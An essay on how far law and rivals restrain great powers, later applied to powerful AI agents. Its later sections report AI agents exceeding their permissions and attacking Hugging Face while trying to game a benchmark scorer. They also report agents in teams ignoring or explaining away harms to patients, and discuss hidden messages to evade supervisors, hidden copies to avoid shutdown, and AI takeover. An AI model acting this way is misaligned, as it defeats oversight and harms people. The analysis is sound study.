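The table compares thirteen of the cases. The last column gives what most limited each power, which is a matter of judgement. A power can be limited and still be far from obeying the law.

| Case | Rule | Possible enforcer | Outcome | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitions of Poland, 1772–95 | Poland's sovereignty | Other European powers | Poland disappeared | None |
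| Italy in Ethiopia, 1889–96 | A disputed treaty | None | Italy lost at Adwa and recognised Ethiopia | Target |
| Germany in Belgium, 1914 | Guaranteed neutrality | The other guarantors | Germany occupied Belgium until it lost the war | Rivals |
| United States and Nicaragua, 1984–91 | Ban on force | Security Council | The United States paid nothing | Domestic institution (Congress) |
| US steel tariffs, 2002–03 | WTO safeguard rules | The EU and other winners | Bush lifted the tariffs | Rivals |
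| US gambling dispute with Antigua | WTO services rules | Antigua | No settlement | None |
| South China Sea award, 2016 | Law of the sea | None | China rejected the award | Rival, at Scarborough Shoal only |
| Chagos opinion, 2019 | Decolonisation | None | Britain agreed to hand over the islands but still runs them | Own interest |
| New START, 2011–26 | Limits on nuclear weapons | The other party | Both sides roughly kept the limits, but Russia stopped inspections | Rival |
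| Russia in Ukraine, since 2022 | Ban on force | Security Council | The war continues | Target, armed by rivals |
| US tariffs, since 2025 | WTO tariff ceilings | Other WTO members | American judges struck some down, and the government replaced them | Domestic institution (courts) |
| United States in Venezuela, 2026 | Ban on force | Security Council | The United States holds Maduro and controls the oil money | None |
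| United States in Iran, 2026 | Ban on force | Security Council | The war continues with narrower American aims | Target |

In these cases, no international body stopped a great power by its own strength. Where something did limit the great power, someone could usually impose a loss it cared about. Poland, Antigua and Venezuela could impose almost no such loss.

The cases differ in when that loss arrived. The EU announced its tariffs in advance, so Bush could avoid them by complying. Ukraine and Iran did most of their damage after they were attacked, when their attackers could not withdraw without admitting failure. The law's role also varied. It set a date on which the EU could retaliate, but it's hard to find any sign that law made the United States narrow its aims in Iran.

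### Why famous breaches mislead

Thirteen disputes that people still argue about are a poor sample of how great powers behave. News coverage focuses on violations and seldom mentions routine compliance, such as China leaving American diplomats alone. A list of famous cases will therefore make great powers look more lawless than they are.

The usual corrective is Louis Henkin's estimate, quoted in *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*, that states mostly obey international law and keep "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". It would be hard to support this with a count, since nobody has a list of every occasion on which a state could have broken a rule. The estimate also gives every obligation the same weight. A government that delivered foreign mail and respected every embassy but invaded a neighbour once a decade would still fit Henkin's description.

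Lupu asks whether states would have behaved the same way without the law. Simmons, a political scientist, reviewed research on treaty violations and found that almost all studies of treaties' influence have serious trouble answering this question. States write treaties for a purpose and choose whether to join, so that purpose may explain behaviour that researchers credit to the treaty. So although famous breaches make the law look weaker than it is, compliance rates can overstate its influence.

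### Treaties that ask for little

A good compliance record may mean only that states promised very little. In the early 1990s, several scholars concluded from such records that punishment hardly matters. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen change, and recommended talks and technical help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with a story in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A school board member finds that an orchestra with far fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than one that kept its full schedule, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the first orchestra switched to easier music.

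They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They used a repeated game to show why depth matters. In the game, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and value the next period at 95 percent of the present one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if a country that cheats is punished for two periods. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

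Some of the best-known treaties were shallow by this measure. The 1972 agreement on missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at what the two sides already had or were building. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, so those cuts can't owe much to the threat of outcasting. In trade, by contrast, governments accepted deeper commitments in the 1990s and at the same time made retaliation much harder to block.

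The nuclear treaties of 1987 and 1991 are harder to explain, because they required deep cuts but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that soon ceased to exist. A better answer, suggested by their own model, is that each side could punish a breach by building more missiles, since they accept that enforcement need not come from an institution.

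The argument about shallow treaties probably applies most strongly to great powers, because they have the most influence over the terms of treaties. A great power that follows rules it largely wrote may be restrained very little by them. But it can also misjudge how much it has agreed to. The United States helped design the WTO's appeals court and later disabled it, complaining that the judges had invented obligations.

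### Does signing change anything?

The most thorough attempt to separate a treaty's effect from the kind of state that signs it concerns a rule about foreign currency. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for things like imports. Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

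*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used the same data, on as many as 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and reached a much more sceptical conclusion. Countries that had signed the treaty restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for the rest. But most of the change came before signing. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years beforehand. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions, so comparing countries that had signed with the rest overstates the treaty's effect.

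Some reasons for signing, such as a government's belief in free markets, don't appear in any dataset. To account for them, von Stein built a model with linked equations for who signs, how signatories behave and how non-signatories behave. The unmeasured factors that made a state more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. She concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

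Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments already willing to comply and still constrain them. A government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis that tempts it to violate the treaty, and by then its reputation is at stake. They added that a government that plans to sign may remove restrictions early to be sure it can comply, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for the improvement.

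Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. The new model put the treaty's effect at 13 points rather than 27, but it differed from the old one in several ways, especially in how it treated the time since a country's last restriction. When they changed only the allowance for hidden factors, the estimate fell from 16 points to 13. They also found that one variable in the equation for signing predicted the result almost perfectly, which makes its estimates unreliable.

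They instead compared each new signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar economy and politics and had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 points less likely than their matches to restrict payments. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4 to 43 points, which includes the sceptical estimate of 13. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences. The promise probably helped some governments avoid returning to restrictions in the first year or two, but the data can't show how much it helped.

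These data show even less about the strongest states. The United States, Britain and France had all accepted Article VIII before the data begin in 1967, so the data don't allow a comparison of their behaviour before and after acceptance. Each country also counts equally in each year, so a finding about the average member could hold even if the great powers ignored the rule.

### Treaties in bulk

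One rule about currency payments is too little evidence to judge all treaties. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a briefing by two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

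Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Downs and colleagues cite the strategist Fred Iklé, who asked in 1961 what happens after someone detects a violation. His question helps make sense of this result. New START's inspections were useful because each side could load more warheads if it disliked what it saw. A human rights committee can publish a report, but often nobody will act on it.

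The review also found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing change governments' attitudes. But the IMF data show that the same pattern can appear when governments change course first and sign afterwards.

Finding no measurable effect is a weaker result than the briefing's title suggests, and the researchers accept that some treaties may lack good studies. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, they converted each into a statistic that depends on the size of both the study and the effect. Their most striking result, that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, needs particular caution. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it, which leaves hardly any non-members for comparison.

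The review covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia, where the parties were most evenly matched. Trade treaties did well on average, but a small state cannot predict from that average how a large one will treat it. Antigua's failure to collect from the United States is consistent with the good average.

### Retaliation in wartime

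The laws of war are a hard test of enforcement without a police force, because states already at war can hardly threaten each other with worse relations. Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) examines twentieth-century wars between states. Each case in the data is one side's conduct towards one enemy on a single issue, such as prisoners, civilians or poison gas. Morrow graded each case on a four-step scale and had direct evidence for 947 of them.

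| Level of compliance | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 385 | 41% |
| High | 306 | 32% |
| Low | 195 | 21% |
| None | 61 | 6% |

States complied least on the treatment of civilians and most on chemical and biological weapons. Morrow argues that this is because any soldier can shoot a prisoner or a civilian, even against orders, while only a government can supply poison gas. A state attacked with gas therefore knows whom to blame, but after a massacre it may not know whether the enemy's government wanted the killing, so it can't tell whether retaliation would do any good.

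The two sides in a war also tended to behave alike. In a table of 1,066 cases, which counts each pair of enemies twice, once from each side, their grades matched in 580 and differed by more than one step in only 76. Similar conduct doesn't prove that either side was reacting to the other, since a brutal war may make both armies behave worse. Morrow therefore used a statistical method meant to separate each side's influence on the other, and controlled for the issue and other conditions. The finished book, *Order within Anarchy*, reports that compliance and reciprocity were stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

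*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), an earlier article from the same project, found, however, that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. That suggests signatures alone do little to change behaviour. But a treaty does make it clearer what counts as a violation, and so when retaliation is justified.

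Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to isolate this effect. Chilton, reviewing Morrow's book, writes that Germany reciprocated humane treatment of prisoners but did not apply its legal commitments to Soviet prisoners, whose government had not ratified the treaties. Around three million of them died. Nazi racial ideology explains this at least as well as the missing ratification does. The 1929 treaty on prisoners did not bind Germany towards a country that had not joined it, but customary law still forbade killing or mistreating prisoners.

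Morrow set out arguments that superior strength makes a state more lawful in war and arguments that it makes a state less so, and thought they might cancel out. A much stronger side can show restraint because it expects to win anyway. But it may also break the rules to shock its enemy into surrender, and a side that is winning can often protect itself from reprisals. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Italy had ratified the ban on gas, yet used it in 1935–36 against Ethiopia, which had none.

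Because Morrow's cases begin once a war is under way, they can't show whether law ever keeps a great power from starting one.

### When a permanent member loses in court

The permanent members of the Security Council have lost so few cases at the International Court of Justice that a compliance rate for them would mean little, so the individual judgments are more informative. Britain lost to Norway in 1951 and accepted its fishing limits. Two years later the Court awarded Britain the Minquiers and Ecrehos, some rocky islets between Jersey and Normandy, and France respected the judgment. France and Britain had agreed to bring that dispute to court, and either could accept losing it, so their good behaviour is a small example of states complying when little is demanded of them.

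The American record is worse, though presidential defiance doesn't explain all of it. In 2004 the Court ruled that the United States must review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans because the police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply but withdrew from the agreement that had let Mexico sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the judgment was not enforceable in American courts without a law from Congress, and that the president could not enforce it alone. Texas executed one of the 51, José Medellín, that August.

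Domestic institutions can therefore block compliance as well as compel it. Congress had restrained the war in Nicaragua by refusing to fund it, but its failure to pass a law in the Mexican case left the judgment without force. A study that recorded only that the United States disobeyed would not distinguish a president who tried to comply from one who refused.

### Fewer conquests and many small seizures

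The history of conquest offers the best evidence that a rule might have changed what strong states do. In *The Internationalists* (2017), Hathaway and Shapiro counted conquests before and after the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy. From 1816 to 1928 there was about one conquest every ten months, and after 1948 about one every four years. The average state's chance of losing territory in a given year fell from 1.33 to 0.17 percent, and the area that changed hands each year fell by about 95 percent.

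The decline did not begin in 1928, since Japan, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union all seized land over the next dozen years. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the victors of the Second World War reversed most of the conquests made after the pact but left earlier ones alone. This is good evidence that the date mattered to them. But the Soviet Union, one of the victors, kept the Baltic states and eastern Poland. Comparing two periods also can't separate the pact's effect from that of nuclear weapons.

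Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected more complete data on attempts at conquest and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Attempts to take whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied large territories, while since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which introduces his new book *Taking Territory*, also describes fewer large conquests and persistent small ones.

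These findings are compatible, since many small seizures can add up to little land. Together they suggest that states may have learned to take amounts too small for anyone to fight over. That would benefit most of the world's population, but a strong state would still be free to keep taking small pieces of a weak neighbour's land.

The small size of the prizes is puzzling if states are calculating what they gain. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of the land usually can't explain why states seize it. They argue that seizures are more often meant to be seen, and often begin with officers who hope to advance their careers. If they are right, a threat that would deter a government may not deter the officers who begin the seizure.

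Scholars have also recently questioned whether a post-war norm caused the decline. Goettlich disputes the usual account that this norm began after the Second World War, since European powers already refrained from seizing one another's colonies in the nineteenth century. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) tests whether the norm explains the decline, looking at both recognised states and unrecognised groups. Death rates fell even more among the unrecognised groups after 1945.

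Hathaway and Shapiro's figures and Altman's 2020 article predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which RealClearWorld calls an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire country. The land Russia holds there is several times the area that changed hands in an average year after 1948. Counts of conquests also miss other ways a great power can dominate a country. The United States annexed nothing when it seized Maduro and took control of Venezuela's oil money, so a dataset of conquests would not record either action.

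### Rivals who failed to combine

Rivals may be able to restrain a great power even if law can't. Scholars of international relations call it balancing when states arm or form alliances to stop a stronger state. According to the traditional theory, balancing will keep any one state from dominating the rest for long. Most of the evidence for this theory comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany.

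Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth brought together specialists in *The balance of power in world history* to see whether the theory holds elsewhere, including in the ancient Near East, India and China. Wohlforth and eight colleagues reported the results of eight case studies in a 2007 article. States sometimes balanced, but dominant powers still emerged regularly. Where none emerged, balancing did little to explain it. Often the would-be conqueror couldn't govern so much territory.

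The clearest failure was in China before 221 BC, where six large states had good reason to combine against the rising state of Qin. They formed several alliances, but Qin broke these up with bribes, threats and separate deals, then conquered all six states. Each state would have gained from stopping Qin but preferred that the others do the fighting. Every conquest also gave Qin more land and soldiers for the next one.

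Defenders of balance-of-power theory can fairly say they never claimed that a balance always forms. As Morrow notes, the school that relies most on the theory accepts that states often try to leave a threat for others to deal with. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, but that a weaker version might hold, in which states feel pressure to balance but the pressure doesn't reliably produce a balance. That weaker version can't be used to predict whether a threatened country will get help.

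This research has the advantage over the statistical studies of covering the strongest states rather than the average one. But it covers only eight histories, and none of those states had nuclear weapons. Qin could conquer a rival once it had beaten its army, whereas a modern power with nuclear-armed submarines can threaten a conqueror even after losing a war on land. Nuclear weapons therefore make it much less likely that one power will conquer all the others, but they do little for countries that have none, and they don't help much in trade disputes. In 2025 most governments facing American tariffs made separate deals, as Qin's neighbours had, and China did most of the retaliating on its own.

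## Whether states or corporations are the closer precedent for powerful AI agents

People looking for a precedent for powerful AI agents have often chosen corporations rather than great powers. The choice matters because large companies usually obey the courts of the countries they operate in, while great powers have obeyed international courts mainly when their rivals, their own institutions or their own interests gave them a reason to.

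### Grace's corporations

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), the researcher Katja Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" to test a common argument that advanced AI will probably end in disaster. According to that argument, people will build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, most of those goals would be terrible for humanity if achieved, and the systems would be able to take control of the future. Corporations also pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual's ability. Their aims differ from the public's, and a company that cared only about revenue could do great harm. Yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity.

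Grace does not conclude that AI is safe, because corporations may be less dangerous for reasons that would not apply to AI. For example, they may be limited by consisting of people, or by not being smart or coherent enough. She argues that anyone making the case for alarm then has to give those reasons and show that AI lacks the same limits.

The obvious objection to using corporations as the precedent is that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments also have a much worse record. They have enslaved and killed millions of people, and they have built nuclear arsenals that they apparently came close to using several times. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever, but new technology could change that.

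Corporations may also owe their better record to governments. No government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, though some companies might keep them if they could. Private ventures that escaped this kind of control, such as Leopold's in the Congo, could be as brutal as any state. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army. The record of modern companies therefore mostly shows how a powerful agent behaves under an authority that can punish it, which makes it a poor guide to an agent that has become too powerful for any authority to punish.

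Corporations could still be the better guide to AI agents' goals. A government is supposed to serve its citizens, while a company serves its owners, and many developers are building agents to make money. An agent could become as powerful as a state while pursuing profit like a company.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, thinks the comparison with corporations is misleading. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out his case. Corporations outperform individuals when they can divide a task among many people, so Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer. But some tasks can't be divided this way. If Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could hardly have played better than its best player. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like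 aircraft design, which would explain why companies often make plans that their cleverest employees can see are bad. Hiring more people also doesn't make each person think faster.

The people inside a corporation limit it too. Tobacco executives harmed the public for profit, but they would balk at a plan that would also kill them. An employee who murdered a rival's chief executive would take most of the legal risk, while the company would get most of the gain. Every corporation also faces other companies of its own size, as well as governments, customers and suppliers, and the people in all of these groups think at the same speed as the people in the corporation.

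A superintelligence might have none of these limits. It could think much faster than people, improve its own algorithms and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. A two-month lead over the next AI project is small for human engineers, but an AI that does years of thinking in that time could make it overwhelming. Arbital adds that such an AI would not need to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma if it could destroy the other player.

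Most of this applies to states as well, since they also consist of people who think at human speed. Both precedents become weaker as AI agents get closer to the extreme Yudkowsky describes. An agent somewhat better than a good team of experts would still have to bargain with others, much as a great power does. No human organisation would be much of a guide to an agent that could destroy everyone else.

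### Elsner's checks inside the state

Elsner (2025), in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, argues that the state is a precedent for superintelligence. Elsner expects superintelligence would most likely be a system of many cooperating agents, and a state also combines many different minds to do what no individual could. States share some of the problems that people worry about in AI. Officials may pursue their own ends instead of those of the people they act for, and states with very different aims all tend to seek power and survival.

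Elsner finds two restraints in political philosophy that might carry over to AI. One is the liberal idea of checks and balances, in which separate institutions can block one another. The other is Hannah Arendt's idea of legitimacy, which holds that a government's power comes from people's willingness to support it. In her view, a ruler whose soldiers and officials stop obeying has lost power, whatever weapons the state owns. Similarly, a system of many AI agents might be unable to act if enough of them refused.

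The war in Nicaragua gives this some support, because Congress restrained the American government when the International Court could not. But Congress could do so only because its members understood roughly what the government was doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government take this understanding for granted, assuming that the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds.

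Rost imagines a superintelligent authority with limited powers and tests it against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability of humans to correct it, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. The authority fails four of them because of how the arrangement is structured. Better institutions might fix the failures on scope and resilience. The other two are harder to fix, because citizens could not follow the authority's reasons and would remain at its mercy even if it never harmed them.

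Rost also finds that the checks would weaken together. In an ordinary state, a court may catch an abuse that the legislature missed. If neither can follow what an AI is doing, both will miss the same abuses, and adding a third institution will not help much. This problem is serious for checks that humans operate but less so for checks among AI agents, which might understand one another perfectly well. Those agents would also have to be willing to object.

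Elsner also warns that new computer systems could reduce the number of people involved in a state's decisions, which could destabilise relations between states. If a government replaces soldiers and officials with machines, fewer people can refuse an order. Great powers would then become more like the AI that Yudkowsky fears, and their past behaviour would be a less reliable guide even to their own future.

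### Hanson's shared law

Robin Hanson cares less about what goes on inside an agent. He says people choosing a country to move to want productive, law-abiding neighbours and seldom check surveys of their values, and he thinks people should choose machines the same way. While machines are about as capable as people, the best ones to have are able, law-abiding trading partners. Once machines are vastly more capable, humans will be more like pensioners living abroad, with little to sell but with property to live on. Humans could live well for a long time if the machines protected human property with the same law they used to keep the peace among themselves.

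This idea is attractive because nobody has to work out the right values and build them into a machine. It also relies on something the machines would probably want anyway, a way to settle their own disputes without fighting.

The colonial powers are a counterexample, since their law mainly protected them from one another. Pensioners also have protections that humans might lack. They can usually vote, and younger people have a personal reason to keep pensions safe because they expect to be old one day. AI agents would have no similar reason to protect humans, since they won't become human.

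Hanson's plan therefore depends on making it hard to separate the law that protects humans from the law that protects machines. If human and machine property depended on the same records, contracts and courts, machines that seized human property might make their own less secure. Even then, a machine strong enough to defy human enforcement would obey the law only if its values led it to, or if other machines would punish it for breaking the law.

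### What AI agents need from people

A great power needs soldiers, taxpayers and officials, but it can usually force people to cooperate. Today's AI agents depend on people more completely, because people make their chips and build, power and repair the data centres they run in. Grace points out that most of a person's power comes from their place in society, including the right to own things, get paid and hold office. AI systems may get few of these rights. In this respect they are weaker than corporations, which can own property and sue.

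AI agents' dependence on people could end. A state will always need people because it consists of them, but robots might one day run the power stations and chip factories that AI agents need. Until then, the people who operate those facilities have some of the power over AI agents that Congress had over the war in Nicaragua, though they may be reluctant to use it if their income depends on keeping the agents running.

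### Rivals that think alike

There are only a few great powers, but there could be millions of AI agents. Many of those agents will run on a handful of models, and agents that share a model may act alike, so their numbers may not produce a balance of power.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 50 agents built on GPT models a choice between two roads. A one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other almost empty. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. When people joined the groups, they increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

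A thousand agents like these would not be independent rivals, because if one misjudged a threat, the rest might well misjudge it at the same moment. But the experiment is also evidence against the idea that copies will automatically cooperate, since these agents reasoned alike and still interfered with one another.

### Could rival agents combine against people?

Some people hope to keep powerful AI systems in check by setting them against each other, for example by having one supervise another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail. It describes several ways in which superintelligent systems might trust one another:

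- Good reasoners might converge on similar methods, so that each could predict what the others would do.
- They might inspect one another's code, then build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals.
- They might hide messages in ordinary text that human supervisors could not detect.

The essay's main argument doesn't depend on any of these. Strong parties can usually talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to weak ones. Each extra round of talks is another chance to improve a deal at the expense of someone who isn't there. Rivals can end up dividing a weaker party's land this way without liking each other, as the partition of Poland shows.

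The ability to inspect one another's code would be the biggest difference between AI agents and states. States cannot read one another's intentions. American inspectors could count the warheads on a Russian missile, but they could not check what Russia's leaders planned to do with them. Agents that could verify each other's plans could make bargains that great powers never could. This might keep the peace among the agents, but it would help people only if people could verify the agents' plans too.

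A commenter replies that the AI systems might split into opposing camps instead. Systems whose values partly match ours could ally with humanity, and the hostile ones would then form a coalition out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The disagreement is mostly about whether any of the systems care about people for their own sake. The essay assumes that none do, while the commenter assumes that some do, at least a little. If the commenter is right, giving even a few systems values that partly match ours could matter a great deal, because people would then have allies.

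### Speed, hiding and attack

International law and great-power rivalry both work slowly. Leaving a treaty, winning a trade case and loading extra warheads all take months or years. States can tolerate these delays because their rivals also need that long to do anything decisive. An agent that can plan and act in minutes could break a rule and achieve its aim before any human institution noticed, and the threat of a response next year would not deter it if it expected to be out of reach by then.

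Rivals also need to know roughly how strong each side is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. The end of inspections left American planners unsure about a few hundred Russian warheads, but with AI they might not know whether a rival had a decisive advantage.

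It is not clear whether an AI agent would be easier to attack than a state. Data centres are large and cannot move. An agent could try to copy itself elsewhere, but each copy would need powerful computers. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could lead to war. People might fear that an AI was about to gain an advantage over them, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each side would have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

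Nuclear powers face a similar danger, which they reduce by hiding submarines. Hidden copies might similarly calm an AI agent, since it would no longer have to fear a sudden shutdown. But they would take away the strongest penalty that people now have. Nuclear powers can accept this tradeoff more easily because both sides have submarines, whereas people have no hidden copies of themselves.

### A lead that ends anarchy

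Modern great powers restrain one another only because none has managed to defeat all the rest. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, and that the AI might rule the hierarchy itself if it escaped control. Either outcome would end the balance of power and any protection it gave weaker parties.

There are reasons to doubt that anyone could get so far ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear power. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it can be decisive. Grace adds that the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the project. An AI only somewhat cleverer than a person would therefore be no match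 for a whole society.

Governments could also resist. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* criticises people who picture the future as a contest between AI companies, with governments in the background. A company that wanted to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would need control over every government on Earth, and the essay challenges the assumption that governments would allow that. This is a good objection to a company's plan for a peaceful takeover, but it is weaker against an AI that hides its strength until governments can no longer stop it.

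Trying to gain a lead could be dangerous even if it failed, because states have gone to war to stop a rival from overtaking them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack the other's data centres while the work there looked harmless, but they think either might risk nuclear war if it saw the other's AI improving itself very quickly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

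In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on a benchmark of hacking skills when many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 later joined the attack. METR thinks their main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat.

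The incident shows that agents can organise without anyone telling them to. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents with identical tasks formed teams. Some also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments because the results would help the group. The six states facing Qin could not cooperate like this, even though they had much more at stake. But the agents had an easier problem, because a general way to cheat would have helped nearly all of them.

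The incident counts against Elsner's hope that the members of a system will restrain it. METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. The 500 or so that never joined did not necessarily object to the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part.

METR had good access but not complete independence. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. They had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

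Hugging Face, the target of the attack, detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. OpenAI later said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, Insurance Journal reported in *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

### The law reaches the developer

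US states then took legal action against OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August demanding answers from the company about its oversight and safeguards. On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because the company's model testing was flawed and lacked proper oversight. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and calls the company a public nuisance. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

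The suit is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether a court can make OpenAI change its conduct. Even so, the case shows that these agents were far from being in the position of a great power. They escaped their developer's notice for days, but they still ran on its computers, and activity on their message board faded after many of their runs ended on 12 July. A court cannot fine or jail an AI agent, but it can order the company that runs it to pay damages or stop.

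For agents like these, corporations are the closer precedent, because a corporation is legally responsible for what they do. Great powers become the closer precedent if an agent can keep running against its developer's wishes, for example by paying for its own computers in a country that won't shut it down. In between, a company might still be legally responsible for an agent it can't control, so a fine would punish the company without restraining the agent.

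### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 looked at how agents behave in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents acts as safely as a single agent built on the same model. It used five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In this exercise, patients die if the program misses their sepsis.

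The researchers gave the agents two goals that no program could meet together. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated only patients with sepsis, the average cost would have been $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

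The researchers compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, each of whom wrote one part. They ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's ability nor its result on one task predicted how safely its teams would behave.

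Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The single agent's average advantage over teams fell from 24 points to about 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

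The researchers then tried to close the gap. Adding a group chat did not reliably help, nor did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Appointing a lead without the written requirements often helped, but not with every model.

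This weakens the case for relying on checks and balances to keep groups of agents safe. Mutual review, the closest thing to checks and balances in the experiment, helped less than giving one agent authority over the whole. But these agents all worked towards the same goals, and their problem was a failure to take responsibility, not the competition for power that checks and balances mainly exist to deal with.

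### When each agent serves a different user

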